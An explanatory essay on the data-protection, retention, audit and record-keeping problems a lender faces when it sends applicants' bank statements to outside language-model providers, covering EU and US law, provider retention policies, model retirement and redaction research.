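### A bank statement with the names removed

The leading case on sending data to an outside company with the names removed is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

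In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that such pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people concerned. But the data was personal data for the agency when it collected people's comments, and its duty to inform them applied at that point, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. According to Inside Privacy, the judgment helps recipients but changes nothing for the original controller, which still needs a legal basis and has to be open about the disclosure. The Court of Justice did not decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone, and sent the case back to the General Court.

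The roof lender therefore has to tell the applicant about the model provider, at least as a category of recipient, even if the provider never sees her name.

In practice, someone may still be able to identify the applicant after the lender deletes her name, address and account number. Her employer's name still appears next to her salary. Suppose 40,000 adults live in her area, 400 of them work for that employer, 20 of those pay the same union subscription, and only one of the 20 uses the pharmacy that appears in the statements. No single entry identifies her, but the combination fits only one person, and a colleague might recognise her. The names of the friends who repaid her for dinner make her easier to identify, and they are also personal data about those friends.

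The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, follows the same logic. In one of its examples, many people in a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The chance of identification has to be insignificant in reality, though not zero. The assessment includes what a recipient could do with outside help, such as a hired specialist. A contract that forbids identification can support technical measures, but the EDPB does not treat it like a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify people. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* reports that the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

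Six months of transactions would probably fail this test for most recipients. A few rounded monthly totals might pass, but they would be so simple that the lender would have little need for a language model to read them.

Under the EDPB's draft, the roof lender's coded statements are personal data for the provider as well as for the lender, even if the provider can't identify anyone, because a processor takes over the controller's perspective. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. It lists the transfer rules among the duties that still apply to the processor, so the lender needs an Article 28 contract and, for an American provider, a transfer tool, whether or not the statements include the name.

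Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* finds this hard to follow, because the same file could fall outside the GDPR when an independent company holds it but be fully regulated when a processor holds it under strict instructions. The article adds that many readers had assumed Deloitte was an independent controller, although the judgment left this unclear. The objection has some force as a matter of risk, since the processor's instructions may protect people better. But the roof lender couldn't use the difference just by calling its provider independent, because the provider rates the statements for the lender's purposes. A company free to choose its own purposes would also be a worse place to send them.

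The processor rule can also benefit a decision-maker. Suppose a hospital sends coded trial data to a drug company and keeps the only key. If the company can't realistically identify the patients, the data may not be personal data for it. If a model provider then analyses the data for the company, the data's status for the provider would be judged from the company's perspective, not the hospital's, and the GDPR might not apply to the company or the provider. This would not hold if the provider, or anyone likely to receive the data from it, could identify patients. A rare disease and an exact admission date may be enough to identify someone.

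Codes are still useful to the lender as a security measure. If someone steals the provider's logs, a statement without a name does less harm than one with a name.

### The EU's pending change to the definition

The EU's digital reform has not changed the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, objected in February 2026. They argued that the proposal went beyond *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that data can become personal once it reaches someone with the means to identify the person. The article describes their reading of the judgment as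 too broad.

The member states' position of 21 October does not change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but noyb thinks its new article on pseudonymised data would still narrow it. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb fears that user IDs, IP addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The new article could change how the definition applies without changing its wording, so both descriptions could be right.

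According to noyb, the same text would generally allow organisations to process personal data in the context of AI on the basis of legitimate interest. That could make the lender's first step easier, but the lender would still need the processor contract and the transfer tool.

### Health data, bulk data and professional secrecy

HIPAA, the US federal law on health information, also requires a contract. A hospital may let an outside company process identifiable patient data only after the two sign a *business associate agreement*. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data, requires safeguards and reports of breaches, and binds subcontractors. A hospital that sends triage notes to a model provider without such an agreement violates HIPAA even if no data leaks.

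HIPAA has no general ban on sending data abroad, and it treats de-identified data differently from the GDPR. HIPAA no longer covers a patient's notes if the hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier, including names, most parts of addresses and all dates more precise than a year, and knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. The hospital may even keep a code that leads back to the patient, provided it doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or disclose the key. An Ohio hospital could send such notes to a model provider without a business associate agreement, but in the EDPB's view a hospital in Lyon that kept the key would still need a contract under Article 28 of the GDPR. Triage notes without dates may, however, be of little use as input to the model.

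A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by companies and people with certain ties to them. The rule applies even if the data is coded, anonymised or encrypted. For health or financial data, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 people within twelve months. For human genomic data, the threshold is 100 people.

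An American clinic chain might want a model provider based in Shenzhen to summarise 12,000 patients' letters. The rule allows this contract only under federal security requirements, which in effect must keep the provider from seeing usable data. A model that has to read the letters can't meet those requirements, so the rule works much like a ban. If the chain instead runs the same developer's open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no data and there is no transaction to restrict. The rule exempts some transactions, including many that are an ordinary part of financial services.

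Professional secrecy can apply on top of data protection law. Under section 203 of Germany's criminal code, doctors, lawyers and employees of private health and life insurers can face up to a year in prison for disclosing a secret they learned through their work. Since 2017 they have been able to give outside service providers access where the service requires it, but they have to ensure that the provider is bound to secrecy. If they don't and the provider reveals the secret, they commit an offence themselves. German lawyers may generally use services from abroad only if secrets have comparable protection there. An adequacy decision under the GDPR doesn't settle whether they do, because it concerns personal data, and a client's secret may be something else, such as a company's merger plan. Section 203 also protects patients after their death, when the GDPR no longer applies to their records.

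## What a model provider keeps, discloses and changes

Once the lender has lawfully sent the bank statements to the model provider, the provider's rules determine how long the statements stay on its servers and whether the model that rated them will still exist when a supervisor asks about the refusal.

### How long the statements stay

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these can include the prompts and the model's answers. It may keep them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. It doesn't train models on API data unless the customer opts in.

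Anthropic's descriptions of how long it keeps API inputs and outputs differ. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes them within 30 days. The more recent *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain them by default, except for its most capable models. A lender that cares about the difference should settle it in the contract.

Google Cloud's rules for logging prompts depend on the model. According to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts to its ordinary models if automated filters find them suspicious, and keep them for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. Google also sells access to Anthropic's Claude Fable models and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. For these, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

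Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and doesn't make the prompts available to OpenAI. If Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, the company may store a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for its employees to read. So different companies can keep copies of the statements a model rates, depending on who sells access to the model.

Providers keep this text mainly to catch misuse that no single request reveals. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into dozens of harmless-looking requests from several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to everyone who uses the model, including a lender that sends credit files all day and is unlikely to be an attacker.

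Choosing a region doesn't always keep the statements there. OpenAI can store and process data in its American and European regions, but its British, Canadian and Japanese regions cover only storage, so the model may run elsewhere. Under its "Global" option, Microsoft can process prompts in any country where it offers the model.

### What zero data retention leaves out

With *zero data retention*, the provider agrees by contract not to store prompts or outputs after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it on request to customers they approve. It covers ordinary requests, but not features that need storage.

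| What the lender does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the statement text in one request | Covered | Covered, except for the most capable models |
| Uploads the PDFs to the provider's file store | Not covered, kept until deleted | Not covered, kept until deleted or expired |
| Queues the day's applications as one batch | Not covered, kept until deleted | Not covered, kept for 29 days |
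| Uses an agent that the provider hosts | Not covered, kept until deleted | Not covered, kept until deleted |

Anthropic doesn't block these features for customers with zero retention. A programmer at the lender who switches to overnight batches to save money could end zero retention for those applications without the legal department noticing.

Providers may keep some data even from requests covered by zero data retention. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar 24-hour cache, which the customer has to switch off. If the lender lets a Gemini model use Google Search, Google stores search queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, and the lender can't prevent this. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems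 have flagged it, whatever the arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because it has to report them.

A provider can also withdraw the setting for particular models. OpenAI reserves the right to do this for specific customers, with advance written notice. Anthropic has withdrawn it for a whole class of models and keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos models. The rule also applies when a customer buys access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

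Many regulated companies found this hard to accept, and both providers have responded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced a comparable design in which alerts go to the customer's own staff. It has offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until that design is ready.

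Under both designs, someone still stores the bank statements for safety monitoring, but the lender can do this. The lender then has another copy to secure, but that is probably better than leaving the copy with the provider.

The lender has to take most of this on trust. Microsoft lets approved customers look up a setting called "ContentLogging", which reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. Looking it up confirms the setting but doesn't verify what the servers do with the text.

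### A court order against deletion

A provider's promise to delete data usually has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception affected a large share of OpenAI's customers. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what OpenAI's models had written. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that this applied even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. The district judge upheld the order.

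According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

A lender in Cork that sent bank statements through the ordinary API on 1 June 2025 would have expected OpenAI to delete them by early July, but OpenAI had to hold them into the autumn. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving new logs from accounts linked to websites the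 newspapers had named, wherever the requests came from.

Some stored logs are handed to the opposing party in a lawsuit. In January 2026 a judge confirmed that OpenAI must hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March the court added 88 million output logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

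The customers the order spared were protected in different ways. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt because the court excluded it, and another court might not. Customers with zero retention were safe because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. A court could conceivably order a provider to start keeping such logs, but that would go much further than forbidding it to delete existing ones.

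### The reasoning the lender doesn't receive

The lender can log only what the provider returns. Most leading providers don't show customers the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Their practice in 2025 was as follows, and it can change with each new model:

| Model | What the customer could receive |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | A summary, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request |
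| Anthropic's Claude 4 models | A summary, with the full reasoning in encrypted form |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 models | A summary, and encrypted "thought signatures" |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | The full reasoning text |

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it was hiding the model's reasoning from users partly for competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on that text. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which is easier if the model doesn't have to make the text presentable to users.

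The summary is a weak substitute for the full working in an audit trail. Anthropic, for example, used a different model to write the summary. The lender's record would then contain one model's account of another model's working, and that working may not match what produced the rating. If the working mentioned the trade union subscription and the summary left it out, the lender would have no way to know.

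The encrypted copy mainly lets an agent continue its work in the next request without the provider storing anything. The lender can't read it, but it may still be worth keeping, because a court could perhaps order the provider to decrypt it if the provider still has the key. The lender should also log how many reasoning tokens it paid for, where the provider reports this. If a file that normally takes 800 tokens suddenly takes 6,000, something has changed, even though the lender can't see what.

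### Names that point to a different model

A model snapshot has a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Providers also offer shorter names, called *aliases*, such as gpt-5, which point to whichever snapshot the provider chooses. In October 2024, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4o from that year's May snapshot to the August one. A lender using that alias to rate applicants would have switched models from one day to the next without changing its own software.

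If the lender requests a dated snapshot, its requests fail when the provider shuts that snapshot down, which is inconvenient, but the lender notices. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* describes the alias as trading "a loud failure for a silent one".

Aliases can be shut down too. After OpenAI announced the end of its GPT-5 models, a customer asked in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists the alias and the snapshot for shutdown on the same day.

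Some services also replace models automatically. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o installations on 9 March 2026, three weeks before it retired them. A lender that relied on such a service could have used two different models within one month.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027.

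### A replay that nobody can run

Regulation B requires American lenders to keep credit records for 25 months, but a provider can shut down a model snapshot sooner than that. OpenAI released gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 7 August 2025, gave notice of its retirement on 11 June 2026 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

| Date of the refusal notice | Lender must keep the record until | Months in which a replay is possible | Period with a record but no model |
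| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | 7 September 2027 | 16 | 11 December 2026 to 7 September 2027 (9 months) |
| 7 February 2026 | 7 March 2028 | 10 | 11 December 2026 to 7 March 2028 (15 months) |
| 11 June 2026 | 11 July 2028 | 6 | 11 December 2026 to 11 July 2028 (19 months) |
| 10 December 2026 | 10 January 2029 | Less than one | 11 December 2026 to 10 January 2029 (25 months) |

Even if a lender started using the snapshot on the day it became available, the retention period for every refusal would outlast a supervisor's ability to replay it. From mid-December 2026 until January 2029, the lender will hold complete records of decisions that it can no longer rerun. The gap is longer for lawsuits, because applicants have five years to sue.

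Other snapshots have lasted about as long or somewhat longer. The o4-mini model lasted 18 months, from April 2025 to October 2026, according to endoflife.date. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will reach 29 months, so a lender could have replayed refusals made in its first four months until the end of their retention period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is easier to meet. If a provider gives six months' notice before retiring a model, any decision made before the announcement stays replayable for at least six months.

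The notice period before the shutdown is the lender's last chance to collect evidence by running contested and borderline files 50 or 100 times each and storing the ratings. If the roof loan is rated "high" in 37 of 100 runs, the lender can still use that result in 2028. But the lender has to choose the files without knowing which applicants will complain later, and each run sends the applicant's data to the provider again.

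OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated machines that keep running a retired model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. So the model that produced a rating may still exist, but Anthropic's promise doesn't entitle a lender or supervisor to use it.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

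A provider could also serve a different model under the same name, such as a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect this. A tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects a set of answers from each, and checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source differ from each other.

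In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether a model had been altered by comparing its answers, character by character, with those of the original. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compressed or otherwise altered models 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. A different number format or a software fault can also change the answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

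In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that versions of these tests based only on text struggled to detect light compression or the substitution of another model for a fraction of requests. A provider that recognises test prompts can also answer those with the real model. Comparing token probabilities works better, but not every provider returns them.

Partial substitution is hard to detect mainly because it changes the overall results less than full replacement does. If a lender keeps an invented test file that the model rates "high" in 37% of runs, and a new model raises this to 47%, the lender needs about 380 runs before the change and 380 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the provider instead sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that rates the file "high" 70% of the time, the overall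 share rises only to about 40%, and the lender needs roughly 3,400 runs on each side. Using many different test files would help, because a new model is likely to differ more clearly on some of them.

For a closed model, the lender has no trusted copy to compare with. It can only test a snapshot when it starts using it, keep the results as a baseline, and repeat the test every month, preferably with invented files so that it doesn't expose real applicants. These tests can reveal a change since the baseline, but not whether the first model was the one the provider named. A test in March also can't show which model rated the roof loan one afternoon in January.

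### Audit rights and supervision

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how financial companies use outside technology services. Their contracts must state the countries where the provider processes and stores data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the company and its supervisor rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. The company must also have an exit plan with a transition period for such a service.

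An auditor with these rights could check the provider's deletion records, or which weights file the provider served under a given name on the day of the refusal. No outside test can establish as much. An audit would not explain why the model rated the statements "high", and DORA doesn't oblige anyone to keep a retired snapshot running. The transition period protects a customer when the contract ends, but the contract usually continues when one model retires, so a lender that wants access to old snapshots has to negotiate for it separately.

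Small customers will rarely send their own inspectors to a data centre. The detailed rules under DORA also let customers audit a provider jointly and rely to some extent on certificates and the provider's own audit reports. The roof lender may not have these rights, because DORA covers banks, payment institutions and insurers, among others, but not consumer lenders as such.

EU supervisors also oversee technology companies they consider critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank that rents a model through one of those clouds therefore has a supplier under direct EU oversight, but that oversight doesn't cover how the developer trained the model.

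American supervisors have asked for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, April 2026) accepts that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but keeps the usual principles. A bank should still understand the design of the model it buys, have it validated, and compare its results with real outcomes. These demands would be sensible for the roof lender's model too.

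If an American bank copied the roof lender's system, the guidance might cover neither part of it. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes the language model. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, which may include the points table unless statistical or financial theory underlies the points. Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

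When the guidance came out, the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A commentator in American Banker expects examiners to ask about testing and monitoring anyway, and warns that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a lender that pays €30,000 a year for its model could recover at most €30,000 from the provider, however many refusals a faulty update caused.

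## Whether full records conflict with limits on data sharing

A lender that records everything an auditor could want ends up with a large store of bank statements, while data protection law tells it to hold as little as it can. It is tempting to conclude that applicants can have checkable decisions or privacy, but not both. The argument runs as follows:

1. An auditable decision needs a record of the model's full input and output.
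2. That record holds the personal data that privacy law tells the lender to minimise and delete.
3. Replaying a case means sending the data to the model provider again.
4. A good enough model is available only from an outside provider.
5. The more auditable the lender makes its decisions, the more personal data it therefore exposes.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format for decision logs. He sees a structural tension between thorough logging and the GDPR's rules on minimisation and erasure, and thinks technical measures can reduce this tension but not remove it. His view seems right about deleting data but much less so about sharing it.

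### Recording without sharing

The provider has to receive the statement text to rate it, so the lender can keep a record without disclosing anything more to the provider. If the lender stores the prompt and the answer on its own servers, and the provider works under zero data retention, the lender has a full record and the provider keeps almost nothing.

Personal data in prompts tends to spread. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) traces it from prompts to the model provider, to application logs and to observability platforms, where engineers look up stored prompts and answers to find faults. If another company runs the observability platform, that company becomes another processor holding a full set of bank statements. A lender could negotiate zero retention with its model provider and then lose most of the benefit by copying every prompt to such a platform. It can avoid this by sending the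 platform only a case number that points to the lender's own audit trail.

Some decisions also need a smaller record than others. Solozobov's format has three levels. The smallest takes about 200–500 bytes per decision and the largest 5–20 kilobytes. He thinks the smallest satisfies the AI Act's basic logging rule, but not the duty to give people meaningful information about a decision. The roof lender needs the full version for every refusal. It could save storage by keeping less about approvals, but then an investigator couldn't compare them with the refusals to find unequal treatment.

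The lender can also shorten the record by sending the model less text. If its software removes the pharmacy bills and the union subscription before sending the prompt, the record of what the model received is still complete, and the lender improves privacy without making the decision harder to audit.

### What the GDPR lets a lender keep

The GDPR's *storage limitation* principle, in Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep personal data "in a form which permits identification" only for as long as the purposes it is used for require. The principle sets no fixed period. Data may be stored longer for public-interest archives, research and statistics, with safeguards, but an audit trail of individual loans is none of these. When the lender no longer needs the identifiable records, it may still keep figures that identify nobody, such as the number of "high" ratings each month.

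The principle allows the lender to keep an audit trail for answering supervisors and defending decisions, but not to keep everything indefinitely in case it proves useful. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), an organisation should set a retention period for each piece of data based on its purpose, and erase the data once the purposes are achieved and any statutory periods have expired. The EDPB's example of a statutory period is the EU's anti-money-laundering rules, which require some companies to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. That rule applies more clearly to a borrower than to an applicant the lender rejected.

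People can also ask for deletion. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the lender must erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, for example because it no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. Article 17(3) removes this right to the extent that the lender needs the data for certain purposes. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists them:

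- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- public health
- public-interest archives, research or statistics
- the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims

The roof lender would mostly rely on the exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (the GDPR), the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a duty under American law would not qualify on its own. Each exception applies only "to the extent that processing is necessary". The lender may need the prompt, the rating and the score to defend the refusal, but that need doesn't justify keeping the applicant on a marketing list.

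If the lender should never have sent the pharmacy bills to the model, the applicant can demand their erasure. But they may also be her best evidence that the model marked her down for her health. The GDPR lets her ask for *restriction* instead, which means the lender stores the data but may otherwise use it only for narrow purposes, such as legal claims. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the GDPR, she can ask for this if the lender used the data unlawfully but she opposes erasure, or if the lender no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. Privacy law can therefore oblige a lender to keep a record longer than it wanted to.

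### Questions that need no new run

A supervisor can settle many questions about the roof loan from the stored record, without involving the provider. For example, the supervisor can check whether the points add up to 540 and whether the reasons in the letter match the file.

The lender needs to rerun the model only for questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it would rate the same statements "high" again. A rerun sends the statements to a company that has already received them. Under zero data retention, this adds little lasting exposure, but the lender still needs a valid contract and transfer tool on the day of the rerun.

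A lender that ran the model itself could replay the case without sending the data to anyone. The argument about replay therefore depends on premise 4. To test that premise, the lender has to find out how good a model it can use without exposing case data, which it can't learn by improving its records.

### Where the conflict is real

The lender's own store is a target for thieves, and it grows with the retention period. A lender with 10,000 new applicants a month holds the bank statements of 60,000 people if it keeps full records for six months, 250,000 if it keeps them for 25 months, and 600,000 if it keeps them for five years. One break-in could expose all of them, including people whose loans nobody questioned. Encryption and strict access rules lower this risk, but some risk remains until the lender deletes the records.

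Redaction, the removal of identifying details from a text, limits the data shared but can change the model's answer. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on questions from eleven test sets. The models answered each question as written and again after software had replaced names, places and other details with consistent codes, so that London might become "location 1" throughout. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test of answering questions from supplied documents, but stayed at 0.70 on a set of long reasoning puzzles. Four of the five models did slightly or clearly better on a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because the names had triggered false associations.

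In one question from the study, the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model answered correctly. When codes replaced the two amounts, it answered that the euro had fallen. A model that reads a bank statement with coded amounts likewise can't tell whether the rent is higher than the salary.

Anonymisation lowered the average scores of Qwen2.5-72B and Teuken-7B by similar proportions, about 10% and 8%. Deußer and colleagues conclude that it affects more capable models more, because Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost only 2.3. But Teuken-7B scored zero or close to zero on two test sets even with the original text, so its scores there could hardly fall.

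How the software redacts text matters more. On the reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with consistent codes, 0.58 when every city was replaced with "city", and 0.52 when one marker replaced every detail. With a single marker, a model can't tell whether two salary payments came from the same employer. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised did not help.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini read original and anonymised transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the risk of a downgrade by the rating agency S&P. Anonymising the transcripts made the estimates less accurate at predicting actual downgrades. The researchers then asked the model for a score and a supporting quotation on each of ten risk factors. About 41% of that loss arose because the model cited different evidence or none, and the rest because it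 judged the same passage differently. A plan to lay off 10,000 people, for example, may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company.

Wu and colleagues studied companies, and a model's training data may include a lot about them. It presumably includes nothing about the roof-loan applicant, so removing her name should reduce accuracy only slightly and might remove a source of bias. Removing numbers could reduce accuracy more, because they were among the details that did most to restore the lost accuracy when the researchers left them in the transcripts.

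*LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports that judge models preferred answers to unredacted prompts in 75–80% of comparisons, and describes this loss in quality as modest. The tests used small models and at most 50 samples each, and the preferences don't measure how much worse the other answers were. Before launch, a lender would have to run a few hundred files with and without redaction to measure how often it changes the lender's ratings.

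Audits are more reliable if the lender redacts the statements before sending them to the model and logs exactly what it sent, because a replay then uses the same text as the original decision. If the lender sends the full statements and redacts only its log, a replay gives the model a different input. If the rating then changes, nobody can tell whether chance or the redaction changed it. Redacting first may make the decision itself worse, but the lender can test for that.

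The redacted log is still personal data because the lender needs a table that links the codes to the real names, at least while it may have to explain the decision. Redaction software also makes mistakes. The tool that Deußer and colleagues used found about 91% of the details it should have replaced, and it wrongly replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses.

Zero data retention is a smaller problem. It leaves no copy at the provider to check the lender's log against. Suppose the applicant claims that the model returned "medium" and that someone at the lender changed it to "high" before the software wrote the log. A copy at the provider could settle the dispute. But providers commonly delete ordinary API logs within about 30 days anyway, so zero retention mostly matters for the first month. If the provider signed each response, the signature on the lender's copy would show whether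 the response had been changed, even during that month.

### Deleting one applicant from a hash chain

If the lender deletes the applicant's record from a hash chain, the auditor's recalculation fails at that point, just as it would after tampering. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. Its guidelines mainly concern blockchains, whose participants each hold a copy, but it says the same protective measures can also be useful when one organisation controls the chain.

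The lender can avoid the problem by keeping the record itself out of the chain:

1. The lender's software creates a random encryption key for each applicant and stores it separately from the log.
2. For every new record, it draws a long random number, called a *salt*, and calculates a hash of the salt and the record together.
3. It enters only this salted hash in the chain.
4. It encrypts the record and the salt with the applicant's key and stores them outside the chain.
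5. When the lender has to delete the applicant's data, it destroys every copy of her key and deletes the encrypted files.

With $s_i$ for the salt, $c_i$ for the salted hash and $h_i$ for the entry in the chain,

$$c_i = H(s_i, \text{record}_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The toy hash function from the audit-trail example (multiply the first number by 7, add the second, keep the last three digits) shows why an auditor can still check the chain after the lender destroys the key. With a salt of 318 and a score of 540, the salted hash is 7 × 318 + 540 = 2,766, or 766. With a starting value of 1, the first entry in the chain is 7 × 1 + 766 = 773. Without the key, nobody can read the score or the salt, but the auditor can still calculate 773 from 766. The 766 doesn't reveal the score, because a score of 480 with a salt of 898 also gives 766. With a real hash function, nobody can find a second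 pair like this in practice, so the lender can't falsely claim that the original score was 480 while the record still exists.

Destroying the key also makes all old copies of the encrypted file unreadable at once, even if they remain on backup disks for years.

The salt is necessary because a plain hash of a name or an account number is easy to reverse by guessing. An Irish bank account number has eight digits, so a known branch has at most 100 million possible numbers. A computer that tries ten million a second would find the match within ten seconds. A plain hash of the rating takes at most three guesses, because the rating can only be "low", "medium" or "high". The same value also always gives the same plain hash, so anyone with two such logs can link a person's entries without knowing her name.

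Regulators have warned about this for years. *Introduction to the Hash Function as a Personal Data Pseudonymisation Technique* (2019), a guide by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that hashing can leave a high risk of identifying the original message. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the risk rises if someone knows what kind of value was hashed, such as the phone numbers of one Spanish operator. FTC staff wrote in 2024 that hashes "aren't 'anonymous'" and that companies should not claim otherwise. A salt prevents guessing only if it is long, random and secret. If the lender stores it unencrypted next to the hash, the ten-second search still works.

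Key destruction can also fail in systems that calculate each record's key from a single root key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that deleting only the calculated keys achieves nothing, because anyone with the root key can calculate them again. If one root key covers many applicants, the lender can't destroy it without erasing all their records, so it should generate each person's key independently.

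The agent recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili built has an experimental feature that erases a person's data by destroying the key used to encrypt it. The feature works only for records that the software encrypted this way from the start, and it doesn't cover binary files, so a lender that uploaded bank statements as PDFs would have to delete them separately. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also discloses that an earlier version of the erasure commands reported success without doing anything, so a lender should test deletion by trying to read the data afterwards.

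It is not settled whether destroying a key always counts as erasure. The EDPB treats encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data while the key or salt exists. After the key is destroyed, the data stays protected only as long as nobody has a copy of the key or breaks the encryption. The EDPB therefore advises against storing even encrypted personal data on a blockchain. The lender is in a better position because it controls its log and can also delete the encrypted files.

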